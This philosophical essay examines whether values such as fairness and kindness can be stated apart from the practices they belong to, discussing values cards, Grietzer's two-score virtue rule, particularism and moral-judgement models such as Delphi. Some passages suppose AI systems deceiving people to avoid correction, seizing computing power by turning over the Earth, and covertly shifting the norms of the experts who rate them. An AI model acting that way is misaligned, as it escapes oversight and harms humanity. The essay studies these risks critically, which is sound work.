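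They give a reason not to look for values that everyone shares. Following the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, they say that people grow up with the detailed morality of their own culture and can't tell from the inside which parts of it other cultures accept. Breaking a local rule can feel as wrong as breaking a universal one. This may be true, but it only shows that introspection is a poor way to find shared values. People can also ask members of other cultures, or read what anthropologists have learned from them.

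In the exam example, an AI tutor that learned from its students' approval would soon learn to hand over the answers. The teacher would disapprove, so Leibo and colleagues could say that the school should share authority over the tutor. But their framework doesn't settle how much the teacher's disapproval should count against the students' approval. The natural reason for siding with the teacher is that exams are supposed to show what students know, and that reason comes from the purpose of exams, not from a record of who approved of what. Leibo and colleagues themselves accept that appropriate behaviour isn't always good. They cite research which found that women volunteer for, are asked to do, and agree to do unrewarding tasks at work, such as administration, more often than men.

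The framework also seems to rely on at least one general value. Its goal is for all communities to live together without destructive conflict, even though their norms differ. It treats such principles as practical tools of particular political systems, such as liberal democracy, and not as timeless truths. But people can state a value abstractly even if it isn't timeless, and the question "How can we live together?" mentions no particular practice.

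### A dilemma

These proposals all share a difficulty. Suppose the history teacher writes a values card for fair marking, with the instruction to look for evidence of what the student knows and ignore everything else. Someone then gives the card to a driving examiner. If it helps, the teacher seems to have abstracted the value from history teaching, and there was no need to insist on keeping values with their practices. If it doesn't help, it is unclear what the card describes. A defender of the dependence claim will say that the value can't be separated from her teaching, and that she operationalised something else.

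In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues come close to accepting that a value can't be separated from its practice. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how a person's social position affects what they know, and argue that people in different situations interpret, pursue and rank values differently. They conclude that nobody can define a value exactly without reference to the circumstances in which people apply it. If they are right, a card written in advance to describe a value can't capture its exact meaning, and a developer who builds the card into a system can't be sure what the system will follow.

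However, one of Arzberger and colleagues' own examples suggests that a value can be described separately from particular practices. They attribute to Rawls a conception of fairness in which a fair arrangement does as much as possible for the people who are worst off. This may mean that a bank takes care not to approve loans people can't repay, and that a hospital takes care not to miss an illness. Arzberger and colleagues can describe both as serving the same conception of fairness, which they state without mentioning banks or hospitals.

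Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether their cards work in new situations, as intended. They showed each participant some cards written for the question that person had chosen and some written for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards written for their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. This suggests that the cards apply beyond the question they were written for, but the test was easy. The researchers showed each participant the cards closest in theme to the participant's own value, which probably removed many that would have seemed out of place. All three questions were also about how a chatbot should reply to someone, so although the topics differed, it is not clear that the practices did.

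The best reply to the dilemma is that people can operationalise a value without abstracting it from its practice. A marking scheme for one history course does this, and its contents are clear even though a driving examiner couldn't use it. The instruction to behave as a janitor would is an even better example, because a developer can build it into a system today and it works by referring to a practice. So a card that fails outside its practice may still have captured a value within it.

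The card's success outside its practice is also weaker evidence of abstraction than the dilemma assumes, because the card, like Oakeshott's cookery book, may work only for a reader who already knows a good deal. The driving examiner may find the teacher's card useful because she knows what a driving test is for and can work out for herself that she should ignore a candidate's nerves unless they affect the driving. A language model can do something similar if it has read enough about driving tests. In both cases the reader relies on knowledge of a second practice, driving testing, in place of the one the card came from.

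This reply keeps the middle position coherent. But the principle the two examiners share is the one the teacher had already reached by reflection, that a mark should depend only on what the examiner is trying to test. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to give up the dependence claim for that part of fairness, and the remaining position is closer to the loss claim.

Relying on the reader to add to what is on the card also makes the representation harder to check. Klingefjord and colleagues want people to be able to trace a system's behaviour back to the values behind it, but people can trace it only to what is on the card, not to what the reader adds. If a language model marks a student down for an unusual argument, the card may show that the model was looking for evidence of knowledge, but not whether it learned what counts as evidence from historians or from people who grade essays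 in a hurry.

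## A proposal for choosing from within a practice

Even a perfect values card for fair marking would leave open whether a teacher should mark fairly or try to bring about as much fair marking as possible. The two conflict if, for example, an official offers to pay for better examiners across the country in return for the teacher passing his failing daughter. In *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient that rejects goals, Peli Grietzer argues that people who value something usually combine the two by promoting it in ways that exemplify it. A teacher who cares about fairness will therefore spread fair marking by fair means.

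Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". An artist promotes art by making good art, and an honest person promotes honesty honestly. Grietzer thinks people reason this way about most of what makes a life good, and that AI systems should too. A talk between friends has to matter for more than its effects, or it would be hard to say where the good of friendship lay. But its effects have to matter too, or the talk would be a kind of ritual and the friends would have no reason to care whether it brought them closer. Grietzer compares such actions to notes in a melody, which are part of the melody and also lead to the rest of it.

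The word "practice" comes from MacIntyre, but Grietzer uses it more loosely, for a network of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for judging actions, and resources. In mathematics these might include writing a proof, a habit of looking for counterexamples, a sense of which proofs are elegant, and a stock of known theorems. For the network to count as a practice, actions that score well by its criteria must tend to lead to more actions that score well. Grietzer allows that one person's mathematical work, or possibly an AI system's, could be a practice of its own.

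### What good mathematics leads to

Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao listed many qualities, including elegant proofs and strong theorems, and noticed that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with others. He took this as a hint that a single notion of good mathematics might lie behind the whole list. He also thought the best work belongs to a larger story, and that mathematicians have "some undefinable sense" of when a result is "on to something". Descartes's use of equations to describe curves fits this account well, since it solved old problems in geometry and later helped people develop calculus.

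On Grietzer's reading, a piece of mathematics is excellent partly because it builds on earlier excellent work and partly because it tends to lead to more. Grietzer adds that, of the things a mathematician can do within mathematics, the most excellent must also be roughly the best at producing excellent mathematics in future. If no property met this condition, the phrase "mathematical excellence" would refer to nothing.

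The match only has to hold within mathematics and in ordinary circumstances. Persuading a parliament to double the research budget might do more for mathematics than any theorem, but it isn't mathematics. Grietzer also imagines a billionaire who will give mathematicians 100 billion dollars if Jacob Lurie, one of the best mathematicians, does some long division by hand. The long division would be the most useful mathematics anyone could do that day, but it wouldn't be excellent mathematics.

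Even with these exceptions, the condition seems too strong as a claim about what the phrase refers to. If the great Greek tragedies had inspired only feeble imitations and the form had died with Sophocles, his plays would have been just as good, and critics could still say why. The condition more plausibly explains how a standard survives long enough for people to refine it.

Grietzer doesn't offer it as a definition. A healthy tiger will probably still be healthy in five minutes, and the same is true of a healthy person, so this tendency doesn't distinguish health in tigers from health in people. Similarly, deciding which mathematical work is excellent takes a mathematician's judgement.

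If freedom reliably leads to comfort, health and long lives, Grietzer also treats this as evidence that freedom is worth having for itself, because it belongs to a whole whose parts support one another. Many philosophers would instead suspect that people value freedom only as a means to those things. People do defend quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible, without meaning that the technology is its only value. But money also leads to comfort, health and long lives, and to more money, and few people conclude that it is worth having for itself. Such connections seem to be good evidence only about things one already has some reason to value.

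### Maximising excellence from outside

Grietzer thinks that "total mathematical excellence" makes sense only to a person deciding what to contribute to a tradition they belong to. A mathematician can ask whether her field would do better if she published a sketch now or a full proof next year, which means comparing two futures of one tradition. Someone who loved mathematics but couldn't do it might still want the world to contain as much excellent mathematics as possible, but on Grietzer's view that total wouldn't make sense to them.

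An outside planner would have to compare whole traditions, and Grietzer uses philosophy to show why this works badly. If Aristotle's work is the best philosophy there has been, the planner would have to decide whether to fill the universe with separate civilisations that each produce it again. Reasons not to might be that copies count for less, that long traditions are worth more than short ones, or that early work matters mainly for what it leads to. Grietzer thinks any answer would be arbitrary.

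The questions are hard, but that doesn't make the total meaningless. The planner could rank some of these universes and leave others unranked, as someone might with accounting and skydiving. Similar questions can come up inside a practice. An AI mathematician that could run a thousand copies of itself would have to decide whether a thousand similar proofs were worth more than one, and that would be a choice among mathematical actions.

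Grietzer's better argument is that when people work within a practice, others can correct their mistakes. Scientists could spread what they believe to be true by publishing research, or by bribery, threats and propaganda. Citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's work on fraud, Grietzer says that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably end up using the dishonest methods. If they stick to publishing, their colleagues can build on the good contributions and drop the bad ones, so the future of science doesn't depend on any one person's theory of where it should go. This is a strong reason for anyone who might be wrong to work from within, though Grietzer admits that it might not persuade a being that could simulate the whole future of a civilisation.

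A government that wanted to maximise democracy might set up a secret police to kill democracy's enemies, and pay it more for each one it reported. The police would then have a reason to keep finding enemies, and could end up controlling the government. Grietzer thinks an agent that promotes democracy democratically runs less risk of this, because it holds each of its parts to the same standard. That seems right about secret police, though voters can also elect a party that abolishes elections.

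### A rule for kindness

Mathematics has a subject matter, which rules out a good deal of what an ambitious mathematician might otherwise do. Kindness has none, since people can be kind or unkind while doing almost anything. Grietzer calls it an adverbial practice, meaning a way of doing other things, and proposes a rule for acting on it. The agent gives each possible act two scores and chooses the act with the highest total:

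total = (score for how kind the act is) + (score for how kind the agent's later acts can be expected to be)

Each score has an upper limit, and the limit is lower for later kindness. Grietzer gives no numbers, so suppose the limits are 10 and 3 and neither score can fall below 0.

Nora runs a hospital ward and finds a new nurse in tears over a mistake. She could send him home and finish his shift herself, which would be very kind but would leave her tired and short-tempered for days. She could go through the mistake with him and help him finish the shift. That would be slightly less kind tonight, but he would come to her sooner next time, when she could do more for him. She could also humiliate him in front of everyone. Her managers admire toughness and would promote her to a job where she could be kind to thousands of people.

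| Act | Kindness now (at most 10) | Later kindness (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the mistake with him | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Send him home | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Humiliate him | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Nora goes through the mistake with him, giving up one point of kindness now for two points later. Humiliating him scores by far the lowest, and would still score lowest if the promotion let her be kind to millions, because later kindness can never score more than three. With these limits, she will never choose an act when another available act is more than three points kinder.

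Grietzer wants AI systems to value honesty and openness in the same way. An AI that tried to maximise its honesty over its whole existence might deceive people today to stop them from making it less honest. With simple prohibitions such as "never lie", a capable system may find ways around them. Under Grietzer's rule, an AI would have a reason to become more honest, but not one strong enough to justify a serious deception.

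The result depends mostly on the limits. If later kindness could score up to 20, the promotion might make it best for Nora to humiliate the nurse. The formula doesn't determine where she should set the limits, and she would presumably need to be fairly kind already to set them well. McDowell might add that a truly kind person wouldn't count the promotion in favour of cruelty at all, whereas Nora gives it the full 3 points before rejecting it.

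The rule also gives less protection when every option is bad. Suppose the managers let Nora choose only between humiliating the nurse and dismissing him. Dismissing him scores 3 for kindness now and 0 for later kindness, so humiliating him wins by 4 to 3. Grietzer would answer that people can almost always find an act that is both very kind and good at producing more kindness. That may be true on most hospital wards, but it is less plausible in prisons and wars.

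As Grietzer states it, the rule counts only the agent's own later acts. If Nora's kindness makes the nurse kinder to his patients, the rule doesn't count that effect, which is odd for a rule meant to promote kindness. Grietzer suggests in a note that a richer version could add a score for everyone else's future acts.

### Buses and computers

A mathematician who promotes mathematics only by mathematical means also has to do things that may not be mathematics. Grietzer asks whether she is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. The same question applies to an AI mathematician that might open a programming tool, search for new papers, or take over the Earth and turn it into computing power. If the bus ride counts as mathematics because it helps her do mathematics, it is hard to see why taking over the Earth doesn't count too. If the bus ride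 doesn't count, then mathematical excellence gives no guidance about either action.

Safety researchers worry about such cases because more power helps with almost any goal, a pattern they call instrumental convergence. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?* treats some version of this as surely true of agents that care only about outcomes, and asks whether agents motivated by virtues would also seek power.

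Grietzer is hopeful because some practices supply what their members need. Someone who dreams of becoming a great actor could first become President of the United States, and then famous directors would want to work with them. Or they could start at a regional theatre, act well, and get invitations from better and better directors. Acting well builds skills and a reputation that are useful for acting but not for much else. Grietzer thinks training an AI to promote a value in the right way is feasible only if steps like these usually make up for the power it forgoes. This is plausible for actors, who have little chance of becoming president, but less plausible for an AI that could take far more computing power than anyone would give it for proving theorems.

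Grietzer thinks that mathematics probably has natural boundaries, but that these may be most stable when a "support practice" handles everything outside them. People who build offices for mathematicians or give couples therapy work in support practices, each with its own standards. A good couples' therapist helps with the relationship without becoming part of it. The bus ride then doesn't have to count as mathematics, because someone can judge it as a way of supporting mathematics.

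But an AI therapist on Mars might treat a couple there with great tact while turning the Earth into computing power to become a better therapist for them. Grietzer raises this case and accepts that support practices can't rule it out, because their standards cover only the people or practices they support. To stop the therapist, Grietzer turns to general virtues such as kindness, peacefulness and honesty, which apply to every activity.

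So the boundary of a particular practice isn't what protects the Earth. Grietzer calls kindness a practice too, because kind people seek future kindness by kind means and often succeed. But someone who thinks values can be abstracted will say that a standard that applies equally to therapy, mathematics and catching a bus is what they meant by an abstract value. *Aligning to Virtues* makes the same kind of transfer, from the integrity and kindness people want in politicians to the character they should want in AI. Grietzer's account of mathematics may support the dependence claim, but the account of kindness fits the loss claim better. Nora probably learned much of what is kind to a frightened nurse from her years on the ward, even if kindness itself isn't specific to the ward.

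### Where the scores come from

The rule adds two utility functions together, so decision theorists may wonder how much of the case against utility functions remains. Grietzer concedes that a utility function can represent the choices of someone who acts from within a practice, and adds only that the function would look unnatural. This concession does little to weaken the argument, because theorists who can describe outcomes as finely as they like can fit a utility function to almost any behaviour, as the example of Herb's shares showed.

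Grietzer opposes agents that judge outcomes separately from the acts that produce them. Such an agent would rate two complete histories of the world almost equally if they differed only in whether Nora humiliated the nurse or went through the mistake with him, while Nora rates them seven points apart. In an earlier forum post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, Grietzer explained that the formula only describes behaviour, so an agent could follow it without having any such numbers in its head.

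A commenter on that post called the proposal "meaningless, or tautological" and expected it to lead to circular arguments. Grietzer replied by pointing to the two scores and to the condition that x must promote itself. The condition does have content, because some qualities fail it. Reckless generosity fails, for example, because a person who gives away everything they own today has nothing left to give tomorrow. But the commenter was right that the formula doesn't explain what kindness is, so Nora can't use it to work out that sending the nurse home scores 9 and not 6.

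Grietzer expects a language model to supply the first ratings when developers train an AI this way. The developers would then use the trained system to build a new rater, check with human experts that it captures the value better, and repeat the process. Dewey would probably have approved of these revisions to the standard. The values would be exact enough to build into a machine, but the exactness would come from people who already understand kindness or mathematics, and from what such people have written. With this rule, someone might operationalise a value without first abstracting it from its practice.

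### Objections and evidence

Self-promotion doesn't distinguish good practices from bad ones. By the standards of a blood feud, a bold killing is excellent, and it almost guarantees that the other family will attempt one in return. Grietzer admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" also promote themselves. One could exclude feuds by appealing to kindness, but people who are treated cruelly sometimes become cruel. Since cruel treatment may therefore be an effective way to promote cruelty, Grietzer needs some further reason for preferring kindness.

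Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that an AI could do difficult new things without caring directly about results. When a reader recommended Grietzer's formula, Byrnes answered that many climate activists see activism as virtuous, but the ones who make a difference are focused on stopping climate change. Byrnes also expected that whoever solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would be desperately curious about why it was true, or desperate for fame.

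The mathematical example may even help Grietzer, since curiosity about why a theorem is true looks like part of mathematical excellence. The activists are a harder case because they want a cooler planet, which lies outside activism. Many other practices also serve a purpose outside themselves. A vaccination campaign, for example, is excellent largely because it stops a disease, and its organisers should care directly about stopping it.

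Byrnes would give an AI both kinds of motive, but worries that the desire for results would gradually override the other. An AI that wanted paperclips and also wanted not to manipulate people might slowly change people's norms in favour of paperclips, and think of this as giving helpful advice. Grietzer's rule wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If an AI influences the experts who approve its honesty ratings, those ratings could stay high while its behaviour gets worse.

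*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports on language models trained on a written constitution based on virtue ethics. These models did especially well on general safety, but as the researchers made them more like a virtuous agent, they endorsed more beliefs that would be dangerous to humanity in a far more capable system. This is a reason for caution about training models to be virtuous, but the experiment didn't test Grietzer's rule, which limits how much an agent may sacrifice now for the sake of later virtue.

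Grietzer plans to test the theory in a project described in Manifund's *Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics*, which argues that human values become easier to operationalise when people treat them as practices. Donors have given the project $20,000, and Zhi-Xuan is one of its two volunteer advisers on decision theory. In a progress update, Grietzer reported that decision theorists had been looking for weaknesses in the theory, and that designing experiments would come after publishing it. A useful experiment might train one model to maximise its later kindness and another to follow the rule with its two limits, then offer both something like Nora's promotion.

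## Whether good judgement must follow a pattern that can be stated

Grietzer's plan to train a system to rate acts for kindness relies on a kind of learning that children manage easily. They hear people call some acts kind and others cruel, and soon they can judge acts they haven't come across before. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue that nobody could learn this way if good judgement followed no pattern. If they are right, and someone could in principle describe the pattern, the no-rule claim is hard to defend.

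### The learning argument

Moral judgements depend on ordinary facts. Someone hears that an act broke a promise, and thinks it was wrong. They then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and decide it was right. Later they learn that many more people died as a result, and return to their first view. Such facts can combine in endless ways, but someone learning to make moral judgements encounters only a finite number of cases.

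Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs an argument by Jackson and colleagues about how people learn the word "right". On this argument, nobody could learn the word by meeting every right act, so right acts must have something in common that learners pick up on. Otherwise it would be a mystery how learners apply the word correctly to new cases. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a non-moral description of what right acts share would be a moral principle, even if nobody has yet written it down.

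A pattern that can be stated doesn't need a single feature shared by every case. Wittgenstein thought games have no single feature in common and resemble one another only in overlapping ways. Suppose every game involves competition, luck or make-believe. Then "competition or luck or make-believe" describes the pattern, even though some games involve no luck and others no competition.

Particularists have replied that people can learn a word without finding anything that all its cases have in common. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than to recognise a robin as one, which suggests that they compare each animal with a typical bird. Dancy thinks people may learn what is right in a similar way, from typical right acts.

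This is a plausible account of learning, but it doesn't rule out a formula. A formula could give an animal three points for feathers, two for flying and two for laying eggs, and count it as a bird if it scores at least five. A robin gets seven, a penguin five, a butterfly four and a bat two. A real list would need more features, but people can still write down a comparison with a typical case.

Tsu also points out that "jade" refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. He considers "jadeite or nephrite" too trivial to count as a pattern. But that description covers every piece of jade, including those not yet found, which no list of individual stones could do. The example seems to support Jackson and colleagues' view more than Tsu's.

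Jay Garfield objects that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, and that nobody has produced a convincing one even for games. He assumes that people can state whatever they have learned, but people learn to ride a bicycle without being able to state how they do it. Still, Jackson and colleagues need to explain how people learn a pattern that may be enormously complicated.

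### A pattern that shows only in moral terms

A particularist can also accept that cruel acts have something in common, but say it is simply their cruelty. Margaret Little points out that someone can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a person who is easily hurt, or forgetting to put somebody on a guest list. A spinal tap hurts too, but isn't cruel. She thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts share and the spinal tap lacks without using the concept of cruelty. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness, which Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, defines roughly as the claim that no similarity that can be stated in non-evaluative terms unites the things an evaluative word applies to.

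Jackson and colleagues answer that moral words apply because of how things are. People who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who object to contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles. These challenges would make no sense if right acts had nothing in common except being right. This is a good reason to expect some descriptive difference between any two acts that deserve different verdicts, but it doesn't show that the same difference, or any manageable set of differences, will separate all the right acts from all the wrong ones.

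Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, likewise denies that the only choice is between a strict definition and randomness. Nearly all crows are black, and this is a real pattern even though a white one may turn up tomorrow. Loose patterns like this help to explain how people judge ordinary cases. But good judges also recognise many of the exceptions, and a loose pattern doesn't explain how.

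Väyrynen finds little positive argument for shapelessness. He distinguishes a modest version, that the meaning of "cruel" contains no neutral formula, from a stronger one, that even investigation would find no neutral formula that fits all cruel acts. The modest version is easy to believe, since people understood the word "water" long before chemists knew what water was made of. Only the stronger version would refute Jackson and colleagues, and Wittgenstein's argument about rules doesn't establish it.

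Väyrynen adds that words such as "painful", and some biological terms for parts of organisms, may be shapeless in the same way. If so, shapelessness isn't unique to values. Like the disentangling argument, shapelessness also does little to support the dependence claim. It is also compatible with rules that use evaluative words, such as a rule that cruelty always counts against an act.

### Why a complete list is not a principle

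Most philosophers on both sides accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. One could therefore imagine a list that pairs a full description of every possible situation with the right verdict. Such a list might seem to prove that principles exist.

Neither side accepts this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a list would be full of irrelevant information and would explain nothing. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, remarks that the entry for a right act might include that it took place east of Hollywood. A principle has to pick out the facts that matter and help explain why the act is right.

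### How long a rule has to be

The history teacher could make a complete list on a small scale. Suppose she has to decide who may retake an exam, and she records ten yes-or-no facts about each request, such as whether the student was ill and whether they asked before the exam. These facts have 2¹⁰ possible combinations, so a complete list would have 1,024 verdicts.

If each fact always counts for the same amount, she needs only 11 numbers: a weight for each of the ten facts and a starting score. She begins with the starting score, adds the weight of each fact that is true, and allows the retake if the total is above zero.

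That rule can't represent a fact that counts for a student in some cases and against them in others. Asking before the exam normally counts in a student's favour, because it can't be a reaction to a bad mark. But if the student has seen a leaked copy of the paper, asking early counts against them, since they may want time to look up the answers. The teacher can fix this by adding a number for the pair of facts. Say that asking early has a weight of +2, seeing the paper has −3, and the two together add −4. For a student who has seen the paper, asking early then changes the total by 2 − 4 = −2. Ten facts make 45 pairs, so a rule that gives every pair its own number needs 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 numbers.

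Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of killing, which is normally wrong, may be acceptable in self-defence, and is wrong again if the defender overreacts. Similarly, if the school sets a new paper for every retake, the leak no longer matters and asking early counts in the student's favour after all, so the judgement depends on three facts together.

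| Rule | Numbers needed for 10 facts | Numbers needed for 20 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact counts separately | 11 | 21 |
| Pairs can interact | 56 | 211 |
| Groups of three can interact | 176 | 1,351 |
| Any group can interact | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Holism about reasons therefore doesn't rule out formulas. A rule that includes interactions between pairs of facts already lets a fact count in favour of one request and against another, and it is far shorter than the list. A formula is no shorter than the list only if facts can interact in groups of every size, because it then needs as many numbers as the list has entries.

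The learning argument gives some reason to think that good judgement follows some pattern. If the verdicts followed no pattern, a trainee who had watched the teacher decide 1,000 of the 1,024 possible requests would still have to guess the other 24. Real trainees start to get new cases right after seeing far fewer.

Any fixed list of yes-or-no facts can be covered by a finite rule, even if the rule is just a table giving the verdict for every combination. A particularist's best answer is therefore that the teacher should not have started with a fixed list of ten facts. A student who missed the exam because he was pulling someone out of a river adds an eleventh, and nobody can say in advance what the twelfth will be. To defend the claim that good judgement follows no rule, a particularist has to say either that the relevant facts never run out, or that some of them, such as whether an excuse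 is reasonable, can only be settled by the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

Selim Berker objects that if no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it becomes hard to explain what it means for a single fact to "count in favour" of an act.

### McKeever and Ridge's defence of principles

In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the list of relevant facts is finite. They agree that holism is compatible with principles, and illustrate this with a theory on which the pleasure an act would bring is a reason to do it only if the pleasure isn't sadistic. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the illustration a little hasty, because the theory could be restated as saying that non-sadistic pleasure is always a reason, and the verdicts would be the same. The reviewer suggests that particularists might do better to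 define holism as the view that the list of relevant facts has no end.

McKeever and Ridge reject the argument of Jackson and colleagues because they don't think an analysis of moral concepts can settle the dispute. They start by assuming, as particularists do, that people sometimes know what is right in a particular case. To know that she should allow a retake, the teacher has to notice the reasons for it and anything that would cancel them. McKeever and Ridge think this commits her to a default principle, for example that illness is a reason to allow a retake unless something else about the situation explains why it isn't.

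The clause beginning "if nothing else" covers all the exceptions without naming any. To remove it, McKeever and Ridge appeal to practical wisdom, the ability to judge reliably in a wide range of new situations. Because a finite mind couldn't check for endlessly many exceptions, they conclude that a wise person has internalised "a finite and manageable set of non-hedged moral principles" covering all of morality (quoted in Leibowitz 2014, *Explaining Moral Knowledge*). They expect that people will always need judgement, so they don't claim that anyone could apply these principles mechanically.

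The argument relies on a demanding standard for knowledge. A woman can know that her car is outside without ruling out every way it might have disappeared since breakfast. The teacher may likewise know that she should allow the retake because nothing odd has come up, even if the list of odd things that could come up is endless. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar objection, and the view that moral wisdom is a skill that can fail in completely new circumstances.

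This second point seems to weaken the argument considerably. If a finite mind can keep track of only finitely many considerations, morality may contain only finitely many, or wise people may sometimes miss one. McKeever and Ridge give a good reason to think that what a wise person has learned is finite, but a weaker reason to think that it gives the right verdict in every case.

McKeever and Ridge criticise Dancy's idea that a good person brings to a new situation only a "contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters". Their reviewer also points out that they want people to revise their principles when new considerations come to light. Revising a principle may take an ability of this kind, in which case McKeever and Ridge need it as much as Dancy does. If further principles guide the revision instead, people will have to revise those too.

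### What trained models add

Until recently nobody could test whether a finite system could learn moral judgement from examples. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without rules. These programs adjust a large set of numbers until their outputs fit their training examples. *The Rise of Particulars* (Weinberger, 2024) makes the related point that machine learning in general finds correlations that apply to new inputs. This is a powerful way to generalise, but it is very different from stating an ethical principle.

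An early large experiment was Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues trained on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations and released in 2021. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. Human raters agreed with about 92 per cent of its answers in the researchers' tests. But members of the public soon found that it would class genocide as acceptable if the question added that this would make everybody happy. Delphi had apparently learned that making people happy tends to make an act better, and applied that pattern to a case where no competent person would have applied it.

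General-purpose language models have since become much better at this. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the New York Times ethics column. The ratings may partly reflect good writing, and newspaper dilemmas resemble many others in the model's training data.

A model faces a harder test when it has to find the morally important facts in a case for itself. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov, Seth Lazar and colleagues compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard ethical vignettes, which tend to make the important facts obvious. But several models did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that the researchers wrote to bury those facts among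 irrelevant details.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found a different weakness in most of the models they tested, which leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. Their advice could therefore flip when the researchers reworded the question, which didn't happen with people. Part of the pattern these models have learned concerns the wording of questions rather than right and wrong.

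Models have improved a great deal since these studies, so both weaknesses may have shrunk or disappeared. The weaknesses still illustrate how a system can match people on familiar cases while following a different pattern, as Wittgenstein's pupil did on every test up to 1000.

### Who should get the kidney

Some researchers try to fit much simpler formulas to people's moral choices. They might show someone pairs of patients who need a kidney, ask which patient in each pair should get one, and work out how much weight the person gives to facts such as a patient's age or number of dependent children. Vijay Keswani, Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about such decisions to find out whether simple models capture how people make them.

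The participants gave the same facts different weights, as such models allow. But they also reached their decisions in different ways, and many used shortcuts to simplify the choice. Some changed their minds, and some weren't confident in their answers, for instance because the descriptions left out information they wanted.

A shortcut such as "if only one patient has young children, choose that patient" is itself a rule, and it is easy to state. It suggests that adding up weights may be the wrong formula, but some other formula could still be right. The wish for more information is better evidence for particularists, since it suggests that the researchers' list of facts was too short. However, twenty interviews are too few to show how often a fitted model would choose the wrong patient.

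Changes of mind are another problem, because a formula that gives one answer to each case can't match someone who gives two. In an earlier study of kidney decisions, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and their answers to controversial cases changed roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time. If a person was careless on one of the days, the formula may be a better guide to what they value than that day's answer. But if they noticed something on the second day that they had missed on the first, a formula fitted to all ten sessions would average their mistaken answer with the corrected ones.

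### What a perfect match would show

If a future network agreed with good judges in every case anyone could think of, it would show that a finite description of those verdicts exists, because the network would be a finite set of numbers and a procedure for using them. This would be strong evidence against the no-rule claim taken literally. It might be less surprising than it sounds, because a good judge's brain is also finite, and a complete description of how it works would predict the judge's verdicts.

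Nobody would have a principle in either case. The network would be much shorter than a list of every possible situation, since it would capture some pattern in the cases. But people couldn't read its billions of numbers, teach them to a child or use them to justify a decision to someone who had lost by it. Furlan complains that a fully specified set of moral rules would look like the American tax code. The network would be even harder to understand, because the tax code is written in English. Researchers might extract a short principle from such a network, which would strongly support Jackson and colleagues, or they might find only a very large number of small adjustments.

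The network also wouldn't show that anyone could learn good judgement without the practices it came from. Delphi learned from human verdicts, and language models learn from a great deal of writing by nurses, teachers, judges and people arguing with their relatives. A model can learn a good deal about nursing without ever having worked on a ward, which challenges the insider claim. But the model has been trained on what nurses say to one another, in words like "cruel" and "dignified", so it isn't the outsider that defenders of shapelessness have in mind.

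A fairer test would train a network only on neutral descriptions of acts, each labelled according to whether competent people called the act cruel. If the network then labelled unfamiliar acts correctly, the stronger version of shapelessness would be hard to defend for cruelty. If it failed, the reason might only be that it had seen too few examples.

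## Whether a practice can be criticised in the name of values

What a network learns about cruelty from competent people's verdicts depends on who counts as competent. Suppose researchers could have trained one in 1750 on what Jamaican sugar planters called cruel. The planters called some things cruel, such as killing a slave in a fit of temper, but few saw anything cruel in owning people. The network might have matched their judgement perfectly and still been useless to anyone who wanted to know whether slavery was wrong.

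Philosophers who think that values exist only in practices have the same problem. Sugar planting was a shared, continuing activity with its own standards, and experienced planters wrote manuals for beginners. A critic who used those standards could fault a wasteful or violent planter, but not slavery itself. If the critic borrowed a standard from another practice, a planter could ask why it applied to him, just as a footballer could ask why he should follow the rules of chess.

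In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre allowed that some practices may simply be evil, and said that people could criticise a practice by appealing to a virtue such as justice. But he had first defined the virtues by what practices need, and sugar planting seems to have needed only that planters deal justly with one another.

Wicked practices can also last a very long time. The historian Christopher Brown argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and slaves periodically attacked it, but nobody kept up a successful moral campaign against it until the British movement of the eighteenth century.

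A critic of a practice can point to revolts against it. A harder test is an imaginary island where one family in ten has always served the others without pay. The servants eat well and nobody beats them, but they may not refuse work or leave. Everyone, including the servants, has learned from childhood that service is an honour. Harvests are good, and no ships visit.

### Understanding a tradition from within

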